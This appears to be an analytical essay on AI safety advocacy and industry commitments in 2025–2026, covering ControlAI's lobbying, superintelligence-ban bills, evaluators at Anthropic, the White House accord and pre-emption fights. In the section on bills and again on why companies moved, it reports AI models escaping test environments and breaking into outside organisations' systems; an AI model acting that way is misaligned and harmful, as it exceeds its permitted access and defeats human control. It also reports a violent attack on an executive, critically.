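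The best reply to Elmore is that the laboratories would carry on without these researchers. Employees can study systems before anyone else sees them and can change how the company trains them. One writer who thinks outsiders are essential still guesses that employees of a responsible laboratory would be 3 to 100 times more productive at making its systems safe. Transformer's 2025 article credits safety researchers with persuading their employers to devote significant computing power to safety work, but adds that some people see this as "safetywashing", a way to look responsible while building ever more powerful models.

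Employees can also give warnings that are hard to dismiss. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at the AI company Anthropic, as saying there is a more than 10 per cent chance that AI kills all humans within a decade. His job makes the warning more credible, but it also illustrates what Elmore thought would confuse people, because Anthropic is building the technology.

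### Signatures and laws

ControlAI's work in Britain has the most detailed record of any of these strategies. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author, reports that about three staff held more than 160 meetings between December 2024 and May 2026 and collected 125 signatures. Of these, 93 came from Westminster and the rest from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Nearly half of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting.

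Members of the public also sent politicians more than 10,000 emails through ControlAI. These emails produced an estimated 5 to 10 signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails, compared with one for about every two meetings. The emails may have helped in other ways, such as by making MPs more willing to accept a meeting.

Both authors belong to a volunteer group that some ControlAI staff helped found, and ControlAI commented on their draft. They declare this conflict of interest. They compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, three of which appear in the table below. The last column adds the outcome of each demand.

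| Campaign | What politicians signed | Signatures | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ControlAI, from 2024** | Statement calling for binding AI regulation | 125 | 16 months | No law so far |
| **Zero Hour, from 2020** | Support for a climate and nature bill | 246 | About 5½ years | No law so far |
| **People's Pledge, from 2011** | Pledge to support a referendum on leaving the EU | 87 | About 12 months | Referendum in 2016 |
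| **The Big Ask, from 2005** | Parliamentary motion for a climate law | 412 | 3½ years | Climate Change Act 2008 |

ControlAI recruited politicians quickly, especially for an unfamiliar cause. But the number of signatures is a poor guide to whether a law follows. Zero Hour has nearly three times as many signatures as the People's Pledge had, yet its bill has not become law. The People's Pledge had help from a sympathetic press and 81 Conservative MPs who defied their party.

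By the summer of 2026 ControlAI had prominent allies in Parliament. Ahmed's *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (2026) reported that Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP now in the House of Lords, was leading ControlAI's campaign there. On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted. The bill would ban AI systems that could seriously damage national security by overriding or evading human authorities. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* (2026) notes that offenders could face large fines or prison.

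More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, then asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. The Commons is due to debate it on 13 November, but backbench bills rarely become law without the kind of help the government gave the abortion and homosexuality bills of 1967.

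The government has also rejected a smaller proposal, an amendment that would have let ministers order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. ControlAI advised on the amendment, and TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* (2026) describes a similar attempt in the House of Lords. Asking for less demanding measures, as Segerie advises, might not have worked any better here, though an emergency shutdown power is much more ambitious than a duty to report incidents.

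ControlAI has had less time elsewhere. In Canada, one employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Canada is signed on behalf of all Bloc Québécois MPs. In the United States, the group advised on a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and other lawmakers presented on 23 September. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that the bill would ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level department for AI. Pinsent Masons considers the bill unlikely to make much progress, because the Trump administration and the Republican majority in Congress favour rapid AI development.

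Even the introduction of these bills may owe as much to events as to lobbying. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Anthropic then found that its own models had compromised three organisations during tests. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) presents the British bill as a response to such incidents, and Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) links both countries' bills to fears of AI escaping human control. ControlAI had spent eighteen months preparing for such a moment, and had a bill and a list of sympathetic MPs ready when the incidents caused alarm. Italy's antinuclear movement similarly already existed when Chernobyl changed the politics of nuclear power.

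Ministers mostly hear from the industry. According to lgonza, official records for the five quarters to the end of 2025 show at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with companies and their supporters, and about one with ControlAI. In the department responsible for AI, industry voices outnumbered all others by nearly nine to one. These figures don't measure what the meetings achieved, and ControlAI had chosen to concentrate on backbenchers. But ministers decide whether Sobel's bill gets more time, which gives some support to Segerie's preference for the executive.

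Advocates inside institutions can claim bigger results. Transformer's 2025 article credits them with transparency rules in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, testing requirements in the EU's AI Act, and the recruitment of leading researchers to Britain's AI Security Institute. The surge in public interest in AI after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 also helped, and Segerie concedes that press coverage created many opportunities. President Trump later revoked the executive order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its Act.

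### Threats and violence

In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of an activist's alleged threat. Reports described the activist as a senior member of the protest group Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside the company's headquarters and reportedly found a list of other AI executives' names and home addresses in his backpack.

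The suspect had reportedly posted 34 messages over about two years on PauseAI's public chat server, which anyone could join. PauseAI forbids its members to break the law, but it still had to explain the connection and publicly condemn the attack. Its leaders consider an association with violence one of the few failures that could destroy the organisation if they were slow to respond. Segerie's kind of advocacy doesn't carry this risk, because a group that works through private memos has no public following whose actions it must answer for.

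Violent language has also caused trouble for more established groups. The Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy organisation, hired the broadcaster John Sherman to run its public engagement. It parted ways with him just over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. Sherman said he regretted the wording.

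Many people on social media cheered the attack on Altman's house, and Transformer argues that a broad, organised movement would give such anger a peaceful outlet. It might for most people, but if the allegations are true, the suspect carried out the attack after he had already found a peaceful organisation.

Experiments on other causes suggest that moderates can gain from a radical flank, particularly if they disown it, but none of those experiments involved an attack on someone's home. At Westminster, at least, the attack did not stop more than 70 MPs and peers from supporting a ban five months later.

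### Where older movements are a poor guide

The most obvious difference between AI safety advocacy and earlier movements is size. PauseAI's largest march had 300 people, while up to a million attended the nuclear freeze rally of 1982. Gay rights campaigners could also introduce a sceptical psychiatrist to colleagues whom the existing rules had harmed. AI safety advocates warn of extinction, which would harm everyone but has not yet produced victims who could testify at a hearing.

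The opposition is also far richer. Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by AI investors and executives, had reported raising more than $75 million by the spring of 2026, about 125 times what PauseAI had ever spent. An article posted by the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu reports that 25 of the 28 candidates the network supported had won their primaries. Candidates backed by Public First Action, a rival committee that favours AI regulation, won every race but one, so both groups may simply have picked likely winners.

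Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, finds hope in the British campaign against the slave trade, which quickly changed public opinion. But the campaign took twenty years to get a law through Parliament, and many AI safety advocates doubt that they have that long.

Only a few companies can build the most advanced AI. In principle this makes regulation easier, because a government has few places to inspect. Elmore also pointed out in 2023 that nearly all the necessary chips came from one supplier, Nvidia. But the small number of companies rules out the method that worked for partner benefits, where employees persuaded the friendliest companies first and used them as examples. If one AI company stops alone, its rivals can carry on, so the San Francisco protesters asked each chief executive to promise a pause if all the others did.

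Governments face the same difficulty, because a treaty would have to include both the United States and China. PauseAI has no organised presence in China and leaves the United States to Elmore's separate group. Giugni found no policy effect for the peace movements, which faced much the same obstacle.

AI insiders also have different interests. The psychiatrists who voted in 1974 had no financial stake in the diagnosis, and the feminists at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission gained nothing from discrimination. Employees of AI laboratories often hold shares that would lose value if governments stopped the work. A warning from such an employee is more believable because it goes against her interest, but her proposed solution deserves more suspicion, especially if it would restrict everyone except her employer. The same caution applies to executives, some of whom also called for a slower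 pace in 2026.

Funders can have the same conflict of interest. *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026), an article on the conservative American site RedState, attacked ControlAI because one of its backers is Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. The article repeated a claim that the Sanders bill "was drafted in London", although the report it quoted said only that ControlAI had been consulted on it. It would also be odd for an investor in Anthropic to pay for a permanent ban on superintelligence, which would forbid the company's most ambitious work. So there is little sign that Tallinn's money has changed what ControlAI asks for. But opponents can use a funder to discredit a group without showing that he controls it, and a group with 10,000 small donors would have been harder to attack this way.

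## Company and government backing for AI safety in 2026

In 2026 the companies that build advanced AI began to support some of what safety advocates had asked for, and in September the US government joined them. These sponsors can supply access, money and legal force that campaign groups lack. But advocates also want to restrain these same sponsors, so it matters who set each demand, what the sponsor risked, whether the cause could survive if the sponsor left, and whether anyone could enforce the sponsor's promises.

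### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, promised that the company would pause development if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

If Anthropic had paused alone, its rivals could have carried on. But advocates who had counted on the company's pledge could do nothing to preserve it, because Anthropic had written it and could delete it.

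The company did keep another commitment at about the same time. It refused to let the US military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated it a "supply chain risk". TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand people at those two companies then urged their employers to resist the same pressure. A sponsor that accepts a loss to keep one promise may still abandon another, so its general sincerity is a poor guide to which promises will last.

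### The employees' letter

On 28 July, employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller laboratories, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was one of the signatories.

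The signatories feared that AI systems would speed up the development of their successors until people could no longer understand or control the results. They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as the blogger thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

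This is a much smaller request than PauseAI's treaty, since it is for the means to slow down later rather than a slowdown now. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, saying that the world might need to pace AI "at some point", which left it free to carry on in the meantime.

Signing was presumably safe for a chief executive, but some of his staff were apparently less sure. In the launch-day list copied in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), 267 signatories, nearly a quarter of the total, withheld their names. They may have feared their employers' reaction, or only the publicity.

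### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing three steps: outside evaluators with the same access as employees, common standards and limits on speed among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. Amodei did not propose halting training, and he thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about safety from the weak models of the time.

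An example with invented numbers shows why he put evaluators first. Suppose two companies each gain 6 if both hold back and 3 if both race. If only one races, it gains 8 and the other gains 1. Each company gains more by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 3. A penalty of 3 for racing would change this if evaluators caught every breach. If they caught only half, the expected penalty would be 1.5, and a company with a restrained rival would still gain more by racing (6.5) than by holding back (6). Evaluators would have to catch more than two-thirds of breaches to make holding back the better choice.

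Evaluators can catch violations, but the only penalty they can impose is bad publicity. Amodei accepted that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment on evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public.

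Amodei had suggested METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, and compared its role to that of the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not fill that role. It had too few staff, it admitted that some of them had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic could withdraw its access at any time, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator.

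Anthropic gave METR employee-level access on 15 October, on terms that met some of these objections. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal systems. They can publish their findings about risks and incidents without approval, though Anthropic can ask them to remove certain kinds of information only, such as customer data. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may say publicly whether it thought a removal was justified. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, still need the company's permission to publish.

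Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also sets conditions for independence, including that evaluators hold no shares in the company they assess. But Anthropic wrote those conditions and chose the evaluator, METR. METR's main protection is that dismissing it after a critical report would make Anthropic look very bad. It therefore has more leverage than a member of an advisory committee, but much less than a bank supervisor.

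### The accord and the audit laws

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of the whole arrangement.

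The accord, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Until that happens, each company picks its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document names no common auditor and no standard way of testing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

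The government had already shown that it preferred voluntary commitments to legal requirements. In February, the White House told the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican legislator's AI bill, which failed. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and would have let whistleblowers sue.

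An executive order issued with the accord also directed federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allowed. Campaigners use that term for what they want to ban. If the government applies it to every chatbot, a ban on superintelligence will be harder to explain to voters and easier to ridicule.

Anthropic and OpenAI backed two California bills, SB 813, on independent bodies that would verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405, on standards for AI auditors. Their support may have been sincere, but it was also convenient, since companies that already pay for outside evaluations lose little when a state makes their competitors pay too. Illinois has made outside audits a legal requirement, which goes further than both the accord and the companies' pledges.

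| | Who set the demand | What the backers risked | If they withdraw | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's pause pledge** | Anthropic | Revenue and its place in the race | The pledge ends, as it did in February | Nobody outside |
| **July letter** | Employees | Little for executives, perhaps more for junior staff | The request loses most of its weight | Nobody, since it promises nothing |
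| **Embedded evaluators** | Anthropic | Damaging reports | Evaluators lose their access | METR, by publishing |
| **California bills** | Legislators, with company support | The cost of complying | Legislators can still pass them | The state, once they are law |
| **White House accord** | Companies and the White House | Very little | Nothing remains | Nobody |
| **Illinois audit law** | Legislators | The cost of complying | The duty remains | The state |

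The commitments that the companies designed for themselves are the easiest for them to leave, but they still have some use. METR's staff can now look at training while it happens, which no state auditor has yet done, and legislators may copy whatever works. But a movement that accepted the accord as a substitute for laws like Illinois's would give up the only kind of commitment that still binds companies when they change their minds.

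### Safety rules in exchange for state laws

US federal law can override state law, which is called pre-emption. AI companies would rather follow one national rule than fifty state ones, and their allies in Congress tried to impose a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. The Senate rejected the freeze 99 to 1 in July 2025.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft Great American AI Act that would have blocked many state laws on AI development for three years instead of ten. In exchange, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), developers with revenues above $500 million would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, issue safety reports before releasing new models, and report accidents to a federal centre. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands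 in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* adds that the draft required outside audits.

Prominent AI safety groups rejected it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the best known of them, ran advertisements against Trahan. One of its representatives called the pre-emption "incredibly broad" (Route Fifty, *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption*, 2026). On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use it in court to strike down state measures.

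The groups argued that the draft showed industry capture. It would have given companies the pre-emption they had wanted for years, at a time when the strongest safety rules in the country were state rules. The groups also thought a later Congress would probably offer better terms, because voters were paying more attention to AI and states were passing more laws.

In *The Flood*, Leicht argues that refusing such bargains means giving up valuable gains. In his view, the draft would have turned the most ambitious state laws into federal law, made them easier to enforce and strengthened the federal centre that tests AI models. He complains that the advertisements left this out. One of them paired its appeal against pre-emption with pictures of a candlelight vigil for dead children.

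Leicht concedes that the bill was never likely to pass. He worries most about the next politician who cares about dangerous AI but disagrees with the safety groups about copyright or privacy and would accept a difficult trade. After seeing what happened to Trahan, that politician may avoid the subject. Leicht also thinks the groups had limited their own choices by joining child safety campaigners, trade unions and right-wing populists to defeat the ten-year freeze. Most of these allies would never give up state laws in exchange for rules about catastrophic risk.

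The charge of capture is only partly convincing. The pre-emption clause gave the industry what it had long asked for, but the *Washington Examiner* reports that groups representing the industry opposed the draft too, which would be odd if they had dictated it. They may have wanted the pre-emption without the audits, much as companies in the climate partnership of 2007 bargained for a milder bill while their trade associations fought it. The legal research group LawAI called the draft the best federal attempt so far but said that Congress should not pass it without narrower pre-emption.

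Whether opposing the bill made sense depends on what support would have achieved. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the safety groups valued the June draft at 5 and a stronger law at 8, and that their support would have raised the draft's chances of passing from 5 to 15 per cent. Support would then have added 0.5 in expected value. Opposition would have been better if it raised the chances of the stronger law by more than about 6 percentage points. Leicht argues that opposition may lower those chances, because it frightens away the people who would have to write that law.

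Trahan, at least, kept working on the legislation despite the pressure. On 23 July, she and Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers only in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, she released an outline that came close to what the bill's critics had wanted, since any state law stricter than the federal one would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

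Between the two versions of the bill, Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The groups had bet on a friendlier Congress and got one, so the better terms may owe more to voters than to the advertisements. The bill is still only a draft, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Without Republican support, it would fall four votes short of ending a filibuster, and it would also need Trump's signature.

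Meanwhile, in June the White House was negotiating a different deal that would trade pre-emption for laws on children's online safety and deepfakes, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That offer could have split the coalition from the other side, by giving child safety groups what they wanted and AI safety groups nothing.

### Money for and against regulation

The companies and their staff also funded both sides of the election campaign. Leading the Future took money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Anthropic gave $20 million to the group's pro-regulation rival, Public First Action. OpenAI could therefore endorse the July letter while its president's money helped elect candidates who opposed many of the rules the letter might lead to.

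The two networks fought hardest over New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored New York's AI safety law, ran in the Democratic primary. Leicht puts the spending on his behalf at $19 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had been the favourite from the start. The fight made Bores better known, but Leicht thinks other candidates also learned from it to avoid AI altogether, because any position might draw millions of dollars of advertising against them.

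Leicht expects much more of this money, because employees of AI companies will become rich when their employers sell shares to the public, and many of them care about safety. Only a few organisations in Washington are ready to spend what they give. If all the money goes through those few, opponents will have an easy target, and every group will depend on the same donors' approval. Leicht would prefer many separate organisations that disagree with one another, including some that want a pause and some that are friendly to business.

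That would protect the cause against the failure of any one group, but less well against the loss of its donors, whose fortunes all depend on the price of AI shares. A crash in that price, or a law strict enough to cause one, would reduce all their donations at the same time. Foundations cut their grants to black organisations after the crash of 1973–74, but they did not own shares in the institutions that the movement was trying to change.

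Americans for Responsible Innovation shows how hard it is to trace control through this kind of funding. Leicht describes the group as connected to the Public First network, which Anthropic helps fund. The group attacked a bill that pre-empted state laws, and thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* notes that Amodei also came out against broad pre-emption in November. Anthropic may have influenced the group, the group may have influenced Anthropic, or both may have disliked the bill independently. Telling these possibilities apart would require a case where the two disagreed.

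### Why the companies moved

In February Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, but by September its chief executive was calling for the whole industry to slow down. Writers have offered four explanations for this change, which lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| **Outside pressure** | Commitments follow protests, laws and elections, and resemble what outsiders demanded |
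| **Staff conviction** | Employees speak first, and executives follow |
| **Commercial advantage** | Companies favour rules that bind their rivals too, and avoid costly steps that bind only themselves |
| **The summer's break-ins** | Companies move soon after the incidents, and the company most embarrassed by them changes most |

The break-ins are the explanation that best fits the timing. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and the employees' letter appeared a week later. Altman, who had favoured moving fast, called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training. Amodei gave the incident as one of his two reasons for writing in September, and warned that a more capable swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage.

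His other reason, which he gave first, was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. None of the four explanations fully accounts for this. The July letter was also about automated AI research, not hacking, and a week is a short time to draft a statement and collect more than a thousand signatures at rival companies. The organisers had probably started before the disclosure, which then made people more willing to sign.

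Anthropic had also asked for stronger government powers before July. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei described political institutions as very slow, and Anthropic argued in the accompanying policy that government should be able to intervene when companies deploy dangerous systems. The incidents therefore changed OpenAI's position more sharply than Anthropic's.

Some evidence suggests that staff conviction moved executives. Employees had organised across company lines earlier in the year over military uses of AI, and their July letter came about six weeks before Amodei's essay. But Amodei signed the letter the day it came out, so its timing can't show that he was following his staff. Many employees had also worried about AI for years while their employers kept accelerating. Their convictions help explain why a statement was ready when executives became receptive, but do little to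 explain why that happened in July.

Outside pressure explains the events of the summer least well. New York and California had passed their safety laws before Anthropic dropped its pledge in February, and the protests of early 2026 were tiny. The sponsors of three state AI safety laws did call on the laboratories to coordinate on slowing down, in a letter of 4 September published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Amodei's essay followed eight days later, but Altman said that OpenAI had by then been discussing the subject for weeks.

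Pressure may have mattered more in the autumn, since a company that expects Congress to legislate has good reason to publish its own proposal first. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. That same month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law with five elements, including speed limits to keep AI from taking over its own development entirely. Amodei still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

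Commercial advantage explains the form of the commitments better than their timing. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and a limit on every company's speed tends to keep the leader ahead. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic had also filed draft papers for a sale of shares. A reputation for caution might reassure some investors, but a warning that the company's own industry could cause a catastrophe would probably deter others. OpenAI's pause in training must also have put it at some commercial disadvantage.

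The most likely explanation combines three of these. The break-ins and the faster pace of AI development persuaded executives that the danger was near, employees had already prepared a demand that executives could endorse, and competition kept most of what the companies offered either easy to deliver or conditional on others doing the same. If this is right, the companies' support should weaken after a year without another serious incident. Convinced staff would still keep up the pressure, and a binding law would apply whether or not people remained worried. Anthropic's share sale will put further strain on its support, because outside shareholders will then have a say in whether to delay a release over a critical report from METR.
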